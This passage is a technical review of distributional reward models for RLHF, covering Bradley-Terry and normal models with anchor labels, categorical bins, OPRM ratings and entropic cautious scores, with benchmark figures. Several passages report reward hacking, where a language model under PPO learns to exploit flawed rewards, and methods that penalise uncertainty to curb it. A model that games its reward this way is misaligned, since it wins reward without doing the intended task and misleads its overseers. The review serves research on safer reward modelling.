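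With Skywork anchors, the model beats the better of the two Bradley-Terry versions by 6 to 10 points on MultiPref and by 0.4 to 3.3 points elsewhere. The anchors helped less on a second test, which uses the human choices in PPE. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, describes these as 16,038 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare language models' answers. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref, accuracy on this test was 61.3% with Skywork anchors, compared with 60.4% for Bradley-Terry.

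Fang and colleagues argue that learning a variance requires extra constraints, and they cite the similar scores of the plain normal and Bradley-Terry models as support. But fixing the constants and factors can't in itself improve these scores. All the equivalent fits predict the same votes, so they have the same accuracy and the same results on the paper's two calibration measures. The improvement must come from other information in the labels or from easier training.

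The Skywork model itself scores 93.1% on RewardBench, higher than any model in the table, so the anchored models may simply have learned some of its judgements from its labels. Copying is unlikely to explain the gain from DeepSeek-V4-Pro's labels, which raised an 8-billion-parameter normal model trained on HelpSteer2 from 60.4% to 61.8% on PPE. DeepSeek-V4-Pro picks the human choice on that test only 59.3% of the time, so the normal model was already more accurate without the labels. A Bradley-Terry model trained on the same three-way labels would show whether the learned variance contributed anything, but the paper doesn't include one.

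Half of the anchor labels gave most of the benefit. Fang and colleagues varied the share of labels used from 10% to 100% with the smallest model, and at 50% the anchored versions still beat nearly all the baselines on RewardBench.

### Best-of-N and reinforcement learning

The researchers then used the 3-billion-parameter reward models trained on MultiPref to improve a 1-billion-parameter language model. They scored the results on 500 held-out prompts with a separate 13-billion-parameter reward model, UltraRM. In best-of-N selection, with up to 64 candidates per prompt, responses selected with the anchored models scored higher than those selected with the baselines, and Skywork anchors gave the highest scores. Selecting by a lower quantile of the reward also improved average scores.

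In the reinforcement learning test, the researchers trained the language model on 20,000 examples with PPO, a standard algorithm. The anchored rewards produced high, stable UltraRM scores. The plain normal model and the majority-label Bradley-Terry model had done about as well as ordinary Bradley-Terry in best-of-N, but under PPO the language model learned to exploit their rewards, and its UltraRM scores soon fell.

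An arbitrary scale for each prompt could produce this pattern in the normal model, because the scale affects reinforcement learning but not the choice among responses to one prompt. It can't fully explain the pattern, since the majority-label model failed in the same way with its noise fixed. That model gives larger reward gaps than one trained on vote shares, and both failures may involve large gaps.

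### What the variance measures

The theorem assumes that the anchor labels and the votes reflect the same varied human opinions. In the experiments on real data, however, each set of labels came from a single scoring model. Skywork gives each response a single fixed score, and the researchers ran the DeepSeek models at the setting that minimises randomness.

If ten people rate a joke separately and four call it bad, two middling and four good, 60% of the ratings reach the low threshold and 40% reach the high one. With thresholds at −1 and 1, the formula gives a standard deviation of 3.9. But if Skywork's score for the joke falls in the middle half, repeating the measurement always gives the label "middling". The probabilities of reaching the low and high thresholds are then 100% and 0%, and the standard deviation shrinks to zero.

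A model that could predict every Skywork label perfectly would minimise the anchor loss with almost no spread on any response, however much people disagreed about it. In practice, the spread reflects how hard the scoring model's labels are to predict from the features. This is closer to model ignorance than to human disagreement, and a larger or better-trained network would reduce it. The votes still contain human disagreement, and their term has ten times the weight of the anchor term in the joint loss. The learned variance therefore mixes model ignorance and human disagreement in unknown proportions.

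Fang and colleagues find that, on real data, the plain normal model's mean and standard deviation are strongly correlated across responses, and that anchors weaken the correlation. They conclude that the anchors separate quality from uncertainty. But nobody knows how strongly quality and uncertainty should be correlated, and the paper doesn't compare the learned variances with how much annotators disagreed. The success of low quantiles in best-of-N selection doesn't show that the variances reflect disagreement either, since avoiding responses that the reward model understands poorly would also help.

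Labels from several people would bring the method closer to its theory. A developer could get these from HelpSteer2's individual scores by using the share of annotators who scored a response at or above a low threshold and the share who scored it at or above a high one.

Human thresholds would add another difficulty, because an annotator's general generosity affects whether a response reaches a threshold, even though it doesn't change any votes. If taste and generosity are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, the labels would imply a standard deviation of 1.41 for every response. To remove the excess, a developer would have to estimate each annotator's generosity, which requires knowing who gave each label and having many labels from each person.

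## What fixed bins cost, and the 2026 attempt to give them meaning

A categorical model's utilities always run from 0 to 1, which prevents its whole scale from being stretched like a normal model's. But its developers have to choose the utility values before training, and votes contain no evidence about what those values should be. The idea of fixed values comes from reinforcement learning, where the training data do contain such evidence.

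### Bins in reinforcement learning

Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play Atari games by predicting a distribution over returns. An action's return is the total reward that follows it, with later rewards counting for less. For each action, their algorithm, C51, assigns probabilities to 51 evenly spaced returns from −10 to 10. It calculates these probabilities with a softmax, as categorical DPL does.

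After each move, the game gives the agent a numeric reward and a new position, for which the agent already predicts a distribution of returns. C51 discounts those returns and adds the reward to get a target for the original move. The resulting returns rarely fall exactly on the 51 bins, so C51 splits each return's probability between the two nearest bins. With bins 0.4 apart, it assigns 25% of the probability of a 1.1 return to the bin at 0.8 and 75% to the bin at 1.2, which keeps the average at 1.1. The spacing of the bins therefore affects both the target and the loss.

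Bellemare and colleagues chose C51's range of returns after preliminary runs on five games. C51 played well even though it treats any return above 10 as 10. Similar clipping, however, made an ordinary agent that predicts only the mean significantly worse in most games. According to *A Unified Framework for Factorizing Distributional Value Functions for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), C51 usually needs many bins, and developers often have to change the range when a task has larger or smaller rewards. Later algorithms therefore used quantiles instead.

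The researchers also varied the number of bins on the five games. Too few bins could lead to poor play, and adding more always improved the scores. This surprised them, because they had thought the network might run out of capacity. The 51-bin version beat the ordinary agent on all five games and trained at about 75% of its speed.

More bins may not help preference learning in the same way. A target of 1.1 determines which two of C51's 51 bins should get more probability. A vote shows only that one utility is higher than another, so adding bins increases the number of quantities to estimate without adding evidence about them.

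### Any spacing fits the votes

The blog post *(Paper) Distributional Preference Learning (DPL)* (2024) reproduces the code that Siththaranjan and colleagues released. The categorical loss uses only the order of the bins, so any other increasing list of ten values would give the same loss and gradients. The entropy bonus doesn't depend on the values either.

The mean reward depends on the values assigned to the bins. Suppose there are four bins, and response $a$ has 40% of its probability in bin 1 and 60% in bin 4, while response $b$ is entirely in bin 3. The model predicts that $a$ wins 60% of the votes, but the spacing between the bin values determines which response has the higher mean.

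| Spacing | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Bin 4 | Mean of $a$ | Mean of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Uneven | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

To see which rankings are safe, let $S_k(a)$ be the share of $a$'s probability that lies above bin $k$. Then

$$\hat\mu(a) - \hat\mu(b) = \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} (u_{k+1} - u_k)\,\big[S_k(a) - S_k(b)\big].$$

In the difference between the two means, each gap between neighbouring bins is multiplied by the difference in the shares above it. If $a$ has at least as large a share as $b$ above every bin, no spacing can put $a$'s mean below $b$'s. If $a$ has the larger share above some bins and the smaller share above others, a developer can give either response the higher mean by widening one gap. In the example, the differences are −0.4, −0.4 and 0.6, so $a$ has the higher mean whenever the last gap is more than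 two thirds of the other two combined. A response that some judges love and others hate will often have this pattern when compared with a middling one, so the spacing decides many of the cases for which developers wanted a distribution.

Variances and $r^2$ have the same problem. Suppose half the judges put one response in the lowest of three bins and half put it in the middle bin, while everyone puts a second response in the top bin. If the middle bin is at 0.5, $r^2$ is 0.82. Moving it to 0.1 raises $r^2$ to 0.99, and moving it to 0.9 lowers it to 0.43, although the predicted votes don't change. The categorical $r^2$ values from 2023 therefore depend partly on the choice to space the bins evenly.

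The normal form's assumption rules out this freedom, because stretching only part of the scale would make the distributions non-normal. One advantage of the freedom is that a developer can train a categorical model first and choose the spacing between bins afterwards, for example by placing the lowest bin far below the others if it contains dangerous responses.

Fixed endpoints don't put scores for different prompts on a common scale either. If every judge prefers one answer to a tax question over another, placing the two answers in bins 6 and 5 predicts the votes as well as placing them in bins 10 and 1.

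### Ties and the pull towards the ends

With ten bins, a model can represent at most ten responses that each always beat the next. This limit rarely matters in training, because most datasets contain only two responses to a prompt. It matters more when a model scores many candidates. If 64 candidates have a clear order and the model puts each in a single bin, at least 174 of the 2,016 pairs must share a bin, and the model predicts a 50/50 vote for each such pair. The model can still rank these candidates by shifting a little probability between bins to give them different means, but it can't assign high confidence to that ranking.

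The gradient makes crowding worse at the ends. When an annotator chooses $a$ over $b$, gradient descent changes $a$'s output for bin $k$ in proportion to

$$\frac{\hat p_k(a)\,(w_k - P)}{P},$$

where $P$ is the predicted probability that $a$ wins and $w_k$ is what that probability would be if $a$ were entirely in bin $k$. Suppose both distributions start flat over ten bins. For the top bin, $w_k$ is 0.95 and the push is 0.09. For the sixth bin, just above the middle, $w_k$ is 0.55 and the push is 0.01. A response that is only slightly better than its rival therefore moves first towards the top of the scale, and the rival moves towards the bottom.

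Once two good responses both have nearly all their probability in the top bin, a preference label comparing them has little effect on training. If each has 99% of its probability there, the largest gradient on any output is about 0.01, compared with 0.5 for two equal Bradley-Terry rewards. Siththaranjan and colleagues didn't explain why training was unstable without the entropy bonus, but this kind of saturation is a likely cause.

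Even when all judges agree on a pair, the bonus spreads each response's distribution over about five bins, with a standard deviation of about 0.16. If a whole dataset consisted of such pairs, $r^2$ would be about 0.76, and a developer would attribute 24% of the variance to hidden context when there was none. This may help explain why the categorical model's $r^2$ values in 2023 were lower than the normal model's. The released code for the normal model has an optional term that penalises variance instead, but it is off by default.

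### How the released code calculates low quantiles

The code in *(Paper) Distributional Preference Learning (DPL)* treats each of the ten bins as an interval of width 0.1 and interpolates within it to find a response's 0.01-quantile, which is its score. If a response has 5% of its probability in the bottom bin, the lowest 1% covers a fifth of that bin, so the score is 0.02. If it has 20% there, the score is 0.005. Without interpolation, each score would have to fall on one of the ten bins, and many responses would tie.

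With this function, exact ties would almost never occur, so they can't explain why the risk-averse categorical model made so few errors in the 2023 safety test. But whenever the bottom bin holds at least 1% of a response's probability, the score is 0.001 divided by the bottom bin's probability. The score then ranks responses only by how little probability they have in that bin, regardless of how the rest is divided among the other nine.

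Unlike the mean, a quantile gives the same ranking however the bins are spaced, because it depends only on the order of the bins. But the spacing still affects the size of the difference between two scores, and reinforcement learning uses that size.

The code treats the bins as ten points from 0 to 1 when it computes the mean, but as intervals when it computes quantiles. A response with all its probability in the bottom bin therefore has a mean of 0 and a 0.01-quantile of 0.001. This doesn't affect a ranking that uses only one of the two scores, but it would distort a score that combined them.

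### Computing time

The released code compares every bin of one response with every bin of the other in an $n \times n$ table, so doubling the number of bins quadruples the work. A running total makes this unnecessary:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat p_i(a)\left[F_{i-1}(b) + \tfrac12\,\hat p_i(b)\right],$$

where $F_{i-1}(b)$ is $b$'s total probability in the bins below $i$. Updating the total takes one addition per bin, so the work grows only in proportion to $n$.

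In practice, the saving is negligible. Even with 1,000 bins, the full table would need only a million multiplications, while a language model with 7 billion parameters performs roughly 14 billion operations for every word or part of a word it reads. Computing time is therefore a poor reason to use few bins, and a shortage of votes is a better one.

*(Paper) Distributional Preference Learning (DPL)* also sketches a model with no bins, in which each response's distribution is a mixture of several normal distributions. The exact loss compares every component of one response with every component of the other, so ten components per response would require 100 normal comparisons. The author suggests using the same component for both responses, because one judge applies the same standard to both. That might relax DPL's assumption of independent draws, but the post gives no results for it.

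### Ratings that a language model already understands

In February 2026, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* proposed bins that have a meaning before training starts. Its Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model (OPRM) prompts a language model to rate a response from 1 to 9. The prompt lists the scoring criteria, defines 1 to 3 as bad, 4 to 6 as normal and 7 to 9 as good, and ends with "Score:". OPRM then rescales the language model's next-word probabilities for the nine digits so that they sum to one.

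Suppose the language model gives a probability of 0.1 to the digit 5, 0.3 to 7, 0.1 to 8 and the remaining 0.5 to other words. Rescaling the three dig
probabilities to sum to 1 gives 0.2 for 5, 0.6 for 7 and 0.2 for 8. The reward is the mean, 6.8. Using only the most likely digit would produce many ties, and in the paper's tests it reduced accuracy by 8.7% to 17.5%.

This design needs no new output layer. The language model was also trained on ordinary text containing many ratings, so it already associates an 8 with a good response. In the 2023 categorical model, by contrast, the ten outputs come from a new layer and have no meaning until that layer is trained.

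OPRM then trains on comparisons with almost the same loss as the 2023 model, but it gives no credit for ties, counting only the combinations in which the chosen response has the higher rating. This affects what the spread means, because if the model puts all its probability on a rating of 5 for both responses, it gives either choice a probability of zero and the loss is infinite.

For a pair that splits judges evenly, the lowest possible average loss is 0.69, and OPRM can reach it only if the two ratings never tie, for example by rating one response 5 and dividing the other's probability equally between 1 and 9. The 2023 loss also reaches 0.69 if both responses are rated 5. OPRM's loss can therefore make judges appear to disagree about two responses that everyone finds equally good.

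### Training with good, normal and bad labels

The researchers also developed Region Flooding Tuning, which uses a label of good, normal or bad for each response. Suppose an annotator chooses a response labelled good over one labelled bad. The chosen response has 20% of its probability at 6, 50% at 7 and 30% at 9, while the rejected one has 60% at 2 and 40% at 4. The ordinary loss is zero, because every possible rating of the chosen response is higher. A simple version of the new loss counts only combinations in which the chosen response is in the good region (7 or above) and the rejected one is in the bad region (3 or below). These have a probability of $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$, so the loss is $-\ln 0.48 \approx 0.73$. Training can now reduce the loss by moving the rest of each response's probability into its labelled region.

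In this simple version, when the two labels differ, ratings of 7, 8 and 9 count equally for a good response, so the loss does not favour a 9 over a 7. The "flooding" step adds neighbouring combinations until the counted area of the table is a triangle instead of a square. A higher rating for the chosen response then appears in more of the counted combinations, so the loss again pushes that rating up. Without this step, accuracy on one benchmark fell by 1.0% to 2.9%. Developers can also mix in pairs without quality labels, which can still use the ordinary loss.

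For general data, GPT-4o scored each response on several qualities, and the researchers averaged the scores to get a label. They checked mathematics and code responses against known answers and changed the label to bad if the response was wrong. For a separate set of role-playing conversations, six human experts supplied the labels, and the researchers kept only labels that at least two experts agreed on.

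### Results by model size

The researchers trained OPRM on 130,000 comparisons, starting from four sizes of the open language model Qwen2.5. They tested it on RewardBench, RMB and two parts of PPE. One part of PPE uses human preferences, and the other has 32 responses to each prompt and tests whether a reward model favours correct ones.

| Parameters | Quality labels | RewardBench | PPE preference | PPE correctness | RMB | Average |
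|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | No | 87.8 | 61.1 | 61.3 | 71.5 | 70.4 |
| 7 billion | Yes | 86.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 | 70.1 | 70.3 |
| 14 billion | No | 89.3 | 63.0 | 64.3 | 73.8 | 72.6 |
| 14 billion | Yes | 87.3 | 63.4 | 65.6 | 72.8 | 72.3 |
| 32 billion | No | 91.3 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 75.6 | 74.2 |
| 32 billion | Yes | 88.9 | 64.6 | 67.3 | 74.8 | 73.9 |
| 72 billion | No | 89.3 | 65.1 | 64.3 | 73.5 | 73.1 |
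| 72 billion | Yes | 89.1 | 65.3 | 66.4 | 74.2 | 73.8 |

All the OPRM versions with at least 14 billion parameters averaged higher than GPT-4o, which scored 71.3 as a judge. The 32-billion-parameter version beat the larger one, which the researchers attribute to the strength of the original 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

The quality labels raised both PPE scores and lowered the RewardBench score at every model size. The average score fell slightly for the three smaller models and rose 0.7 points for the largest. The researchers blame noise in GPT-4o's labels. That would fit the clearer gains on PPE correctness, where the checked labels for mathematics and code should help most.

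Comparisons with other published reward models are hard to interpret because the base models and training data differ. For a fairer test, the researchers trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with the Bradley-Terry loss, and its accuracy was 1.1% to 2.1% lower than OPRM's on every benchmark. This is some of the better evidence for a categorical reward model, but it may not show that the distribution itself helps. In the paper's timing test, the Bradley-Terry model used a new scoring layer. If it did so here too, OPRM's advantage could come from starting with digits whose meanings the language model has already learned. Applying the Bradley-Terry loss to OPRM's mean rating would separate the two explanations.

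The role-playing test allows another comparison, with a Bradley-Terry model that also used the quality labels, by giving more weight to pairs whose labels were further apart. All the models started from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen. The scores average four measures, most of which check whether the model's highest- or lowest-rated response has a suitable label.

| Reward model | Quality labels | Role-play data only | With general data added |
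|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | No | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| OPRM | No | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Bradley-Terry | Yes | 64.2 | 67.9 |
| OPRM | Yes | 65.4 | 70.2 |

OPRM scores 0.8 to 2.3 points higher when both models have the same information. OPRM also improves in both settings with these human labels, which supports the researchers' explanation for the mixed results on general data.

Training OPRM took 6.9 hours, compared with 7.3 for Bradley-Terry, and scoring took 2.1 minutes, compared with 5.5. Scoring was faster because OPRM has no separate output layer, which lets it run on standard software for serving language models.

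### What the labels anchor

The labels make ratings easier to compare across prompts. In the paper's examples, the Bradley-Terry model scored a wrong answer about exponents (−0.39) higher than a correct answer about grammar (−1.12). OPRM trained with labels gave them 2.05 and 8.14, and even without labels it gave them 3.84 and 6.76. The researchers chose these examples by hand, but a larger test also supports the claim. It used RewardBench responses with good, normal or bad labels that GPT-4o and people had verified.

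| Model, 32 billion parameters | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 69.6% | 26.7% |
| OPRM, comparisons only | 81.0% | 10.6% |
| OPRM with quality labels | 90.9% | 5.2% |

Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Comparisons alone can't show whether a response is good, so the improvement from the first row to the second suggests that the digits kept much of their ordinary meaning during training.

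None of this determines how far apart the ratings are. Suppose 40% of judges would rate a response 2 and the other 60% would rate it 8. Its mean is 5.6, so it ranks below a response everyone rates 6. If a developer changed the values of ratings 7, 8 and 9 to 10, 11 and 12, its mean would be 7.4 and it would rank first. The training loss would be the same for both sets of values, with or without quality labels. The labels help determine how much probability a response has in each of three regions, but not the distances between the regions or between the three ratings within each region.

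The two thresholds that Fang and colleagues added to the normal model provide similar information, but they determine both the mean and the variance there because that model assumes a bell curve. A categorical model makes no such assumption, so it would need data about the size of differences in utility. A classifier trained on human scores from 1 to 5 gets numbers directly, but computing its mean still requires assuming that moving from 1 to 2 adds as much utility as moving from 4 to 5.

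The labels may also remove some of the disagreement the distribution is supposed to show. The method averages GPT-4o's scores for several qualities, so an answer that is excellent in one respect and terrible in another can be labeled "normal". Training then moves the answer's probability to ratings of 4 to 6, even if every judge would rate it 1 or 9. The researchers also discarded pairs as errors when the rejected response had the better label. These made up less than 0.1% of the data, but the rule would remove real disagreement if the labels and choices came from different people.

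*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* suggests, as future work, giving an ambiguous response two or three labels. Training would then let the response's probability spread across the regions for those labels instead of forcing it into one, but it wouldn't teach the model what share of judges belongs in each. The paper doesn't compare OPRM's distributions with repeated human ratings, and all its benchmark scores use only the mean.

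### The number of bins

OPRM uses nine ratings partly because language models usually represent each digit from 0 to 9 as one token, but 10 as two. A longer scale would require extra steps to calculate the probability of each rating. The researchers tested one alternative with the 32-billion-parameter model, a scale from 0 to 9 with 0 to 3 as bad, 4 and 5 as normal, and 6 to 9 as good. Its average score was 73.8, compared with 73.9 for the original scale.

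They concluded that the method is robust to the choice of bins. The test supports this for small changes and for ranking by the mean. But it added only one rating and changed the regions at the same time. It also didn't measure the effect on the variance or on low quantiles, which should be more sensitive to the bins than the mean.

Siththaranjan and colleagues report results only for ten bins. Neither they nor the OPRM researchers systematically varied the number of bins while keeping everything else the same, although Bellemare and colleagues had done so for Atari games. Zhang, Jiang and Yang compared coarse and fine categories in *MOSLIM*, but their models learned from labels for each response rather than from comparisons between responses. These studies do not show whether ten bins are too few to represent how judges disagree or more than the votes can support.

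## How the assumed shape changes a cautious training score

Reinforcement learning needs one number for each response, so a developer must reduce a learned reward distribution to a score before training. The mean does not reflect the spread, and the 0.01-quantile from the 2023 safety test reflects only the low end. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives a cautious score that uses the whole distribution. Under this rule, two responses with the same mean and variance can get very different scores, so assuming a bell curve can change a response's score.

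### A score from an imagined adversary

Suppose the reward model gives a response the distribution $p$. An adversary can replace $p$ with any other distribution $Q$ to lower the mean reward, but pays a price of $\beta$ for each unit of Kullback-Leibler divergence from $p$. The score is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

$$\tilde r = \min_Q \left\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p)\right\}.$$

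The adversary's best choice multiplies the probability of each reward $r$ by $e^{-r/\beta}$, which favours low rewards, and divides by $C = \mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Then $\log(Q/p) = -r/\beta - \log C$. Averaging this over $Q$ and multiplying by $\beta$ gives the adversary's cost, $-\mathbb{E}_Q[r] - \beta \log C$. Adding the mean reward cancels the first term and leaves

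$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right],$$

which financial mathematicians call the entropic risk measure.

Suppose 80% of judges give a response a reward of 1 and 20% give it 0. With $\beta = 1$, the adversary raises the share of judges who give 0 from 20% to 40%. The mean falls from 0.80 to 0.60, and the penalty for the change adds 0.11. The score is 0.70 when calculated from the unrounded values.

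If $p$ is normal, multiplying its density by $e^{-r/\beta}$ and completing the square gives another normal distribution with the same variance and a mean of $\mu - \sigma^2/\beta$. The adversary has lowered the mean by $\sigma^2/\beta$ and paid half of that amount, so the score is

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

### Three older rules as special cases

Developers who train several reward models already had three ways to combine their rewards. They could take the average, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance from the average. Hahami and colleagues show that all three follow from the adversary's score. When $\beta$ is very large, the adversary can't afford to change anything, and the score approaches the mean. When $\beta$ approaches zero, the adversary moves all the probability to the lowest reward. The mean-minus-variance rule is exact for a normal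 distribution if $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$. For other shapes it keeps only the first two terms of a series,

$$\tilde r = \mu - \tfrac12\, t\,\sigma^2 + \tfrac16\, t^2 \kappa_3 - \tfrac1{24}\, t^3 \kappa_4 + \cdots,$$

where $t = 1/\beta$, $\kappa_3$ measures skewness and $\kappa_4$ measures how heavy the tails are compared with a normal distribution's.

The researchers suggest setting $\beta$ equal to the weight of the penalty that RLHF already applies for moving the language model away from its starting point. This removes the need to tune $\lambda$, but they do it for simplicity and note that the two weights have different purposes.

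### When the normal formula falls below every reward

The response with 80% of judges at 1 and 20% at 0 has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.16.

| $\beta$ | Exact score | Normal formula | Unhappy share after the adversary's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0 | 99.98% |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.8 | Almost 100% |

At $\beta = 0.05$, the normal formula gives this response a score lower than any judge's reward. A response that everyone rates 0 would score 0 and rank higher, although 80% of judges prefer this one and nobody prefers the other. The formula fails because a normal distribution has no lower limit, so the adversary can shift its mean to −2.4, below every judge's reward. For any two camps, the formula falls below the lower camp's reward once $\beta$ is less than half the share of judges in the lower camp times the gap between the camps' rewards.

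Hahami and colleagues illustrate the same failure with ten reward models, where eight give a suspect response a high reward and two give it a low one. They still recommend the normal formula as the default for small sets of models, because a few rewards give poor estimates of the terms beyond the variance. With five models, even the variance estimate has a typical error of 71%. The exact formula also needs enough rewards, because five random draws from the 80/20 population miss the unhappy 20% in 33% of cases, and both formulas then give a score of 1.

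Adding the skewness term makes the score less accurate in the two-camp example. At $\beta = 0.1$, it lowers the score from 0 to −1.6, but the correct score is 0.16. For this response, the series converges only if $\beta$ is above about 0.29.

The normal formula also penalises deviations above and below the mean equally. Suppose 80% of judges value another response at 0.6 and 20% value it at 1.6. It has the same mean and variance as the first response, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the normal formula gives both a score of 0. The exact scores are 0.16 for the response that a fifth of judges dislike and 0.62 for the one that a fifth especially like.

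A categorical model avoids these errors because it can compute the exact score as a short sum over its bins, and the result never falls below the lowest bin. But a small $\beta$ makes this score very sensitive to stray probability. If a response has 99.9% of its probability at 1 and 0.1% at 0, its mean is 0.999, but its score at $\beta = 0.05$ is only 0.35. A response with all its probability in the fifth of ten bins would score higher, at 0.44. The entropy bonus in the 2023 categorical loss encourages such stray probability. The score also depends on the spacing of the bins, which votes don't determine.

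The normal form has a problem with scale instead. Fang and colleagues showed that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same factor has no effect on the predicted votes. But it can change the cautious score's ranking, because the variance grows with the square of the factor. Suppose $\beta = 1$, and two responses have means of 1 and 0.4 and standard deviations of 1 and 0.2. They score 0.50 and 0.38. Doubling all four numbers changes the scores to 0 and 0.72, which reverses the order. A penalty proportional to the standard deviation would keep the order. The strength of the caution also differs from prompt to prompt if the arbitrary factor does.

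### Should training penalise ignorance or disagreement?

Hahami and colleagues intend $p$ to describe uncertainty about a response's one true reward. They state that the variance is useful only if it tracks this epistemic uncertainty. DPL's distribution describes disagreement among judges, so all its values can be correct, each for different judges. If it is used in the same formula, the adversary changes who is judging rather than what the reward might be.

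Penalising ignorance is meant to stop a language model from exploiting the reward model's errors. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested this with best-of-N selection in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical responses, then subtracted a multiple of its prediction error from the reward. Unfamiliar responses produce larger errors, so they score lower. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy reached 79.3% when responses were selected by reward alone, but fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% with 512. Each problem has one right answer, so there were no differences in taste for the penalty to suppress.

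*DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the entropic score to disagreement among judges. The method chooses among finished responses without retraining the language model, and can also cap the risk premium, the gap between a response's mean and its entropic score. One of the paper's arguments is that a controversial response's average is harder to verify. If judges' ratings have a standard deviation of 0.4, an average of four ratings has a standard error of 0.2, compared with 0.05 if the standard deviation is 0.1. This justifies caution when ratings are scarce. But with 400 ratings, the controversial response's standard error falls to 0.02, while the entropic penalty for disagreement stays the same size.

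The paper's other argument, robustness, doesn't depend on the number of ratings. The people who use a language model may differ from those who rated its responses, and the adversary represents this change in the mix. A rise in the unhappy share from 20% to 40%, as at $\beta = 1$, is plausible, but a rise to 99.98%, as at $\beta = 0.1$, effectively gives that group a veto.

Zou and colleagues found that, on prompts with high disagreement, people scored the responses chosen by their method higher on average than the baseline's, and the scores varied less. Caution therefore need not reduce average satisfaction. Most responses don't have several human ratings, so the method usually estimates disagreement from how much a reward model's scores vary under perturbations. The researchers checked this estimate against held-out human disagreement, but it could also reflect the reward model's own uncertainty.

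Penalising disagreement can suppress responses that a minority values greatly. In the earlier college-admissions example, 80% of customers lose 1 unit when a grant is mentioned and the other 20% gain 20, for an average gain of 3.2. At $\beta = 1$, the mention's exact cautious score is −0.78 and the normal formula gives −32, so both rules leave the grant out, as the majority's votes would. Mentioning the grant scores better than leaving it out only if $\beta$ is above about 4.5 under the exact score, or above 11 under the normal formula. Researchers proposed DPL partly to expose this kind of loss to a minority, and a strong penalty on its variance would reintroduce the loss.

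Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic score, $\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, from a Bayesian argument. It raises the reward of uncertain responses and would give the mention a score of 18.4. We therefore can't tell from the mathematics alone whether spread should count against a response.

*Beyond Compromise* (2026) raises a related objection, that training on several preferences at once can get stuck at a poor solution, which it calls a "risk-averse equilibrium." It proposes tolerating some conflicts as useful trade-offs while still avoiding harmful ones. Its method uses reward models to stand in for the preferences, so errors in those models can still mislead it.

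Caution is easier to defend when the spread is across requirements that a response should meet together. A medical answer that is clear and friendly but omits a vital warning shouldn't score well overall. *RVPO* (2026) penalises this variance with a similar exponential formula across up to 17 criteria that a language model judges. Over five training runs at each model size, it achieved higher average scores than the rival method GDPO on HealthBench, a medical benchmark.

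Some methods account for both a model's uncertainty and disagreement among annotators. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces rewards when members of an ensemble disagree and when annotators do. The method kept safety violations near zero when Singha added 10% to 30% random noise to the annotations. Unlike random noise, however, a minority's consistent preference may not be safe to discount. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) proposes variance-aware training to reduce the risk from noisy reward models, and notes that scores collected from a population also vary because opinions differ. A single variance doesn't show whether a penalty is responding to noise in the reward model or to differences of opinion.

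### Three reward models with cautious training

Three groups trained reward distributions and then used their spread to train a policy (a language model or other agent that learns from rewards). *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) introduced URM, *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced PURM, and *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) introduced UA-PbRL.

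| | URM | PURM | UA-PbRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution assumed | Normal for each rated attribute | Normal for each response | Normal for each step's reward, with a beta prior on the chance of beating an average rival |
| Training data | Ratings | Comparisons | Comparisons |
| Uncertainty the researchers aimed to measure | Disagreement, from the variance; ignorance, from gaps between three models | Both, from overlap with other responses' distributions | Ignorance due to few comparisons |
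| Use in training | Penalise or discard uncertain responses | Subtract a multiple of the overlap | Maximise the average of the worst outcomes |

None of the three uses Hahami and colleagues' formula, so they test cautious training in general.

### URM: a variance that also tracks ignorance

Lou and colleagues fitted URM to ratings from HelpSteer2 in two ways. The first used maximum likelihood, and the second drew a reward from the normal distribution and minimised its squared distance from the rating $R$. The expected loss in the second version is $(\mu - R)^2 + \sigma^2$, so training shrinks the spread towards zero however much the ratings vary. The second version still scored higher on RewardBench, 89.9 against 87.6 when both started from FsfairX, so a good benchmark score does not show that a model's spread is informative. The researchers used the likelihood version to measure uncertainty.

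They treated its variance as aleatoric, but found it much larger for multiplication problems such as 233 × 6,124, which they used as examples of unfamiliar text. Differences in taste can't explain this, because the product of two numbers isn't a matter of preference, so the variance must also have reflected the model's unfamiliarity with the text.

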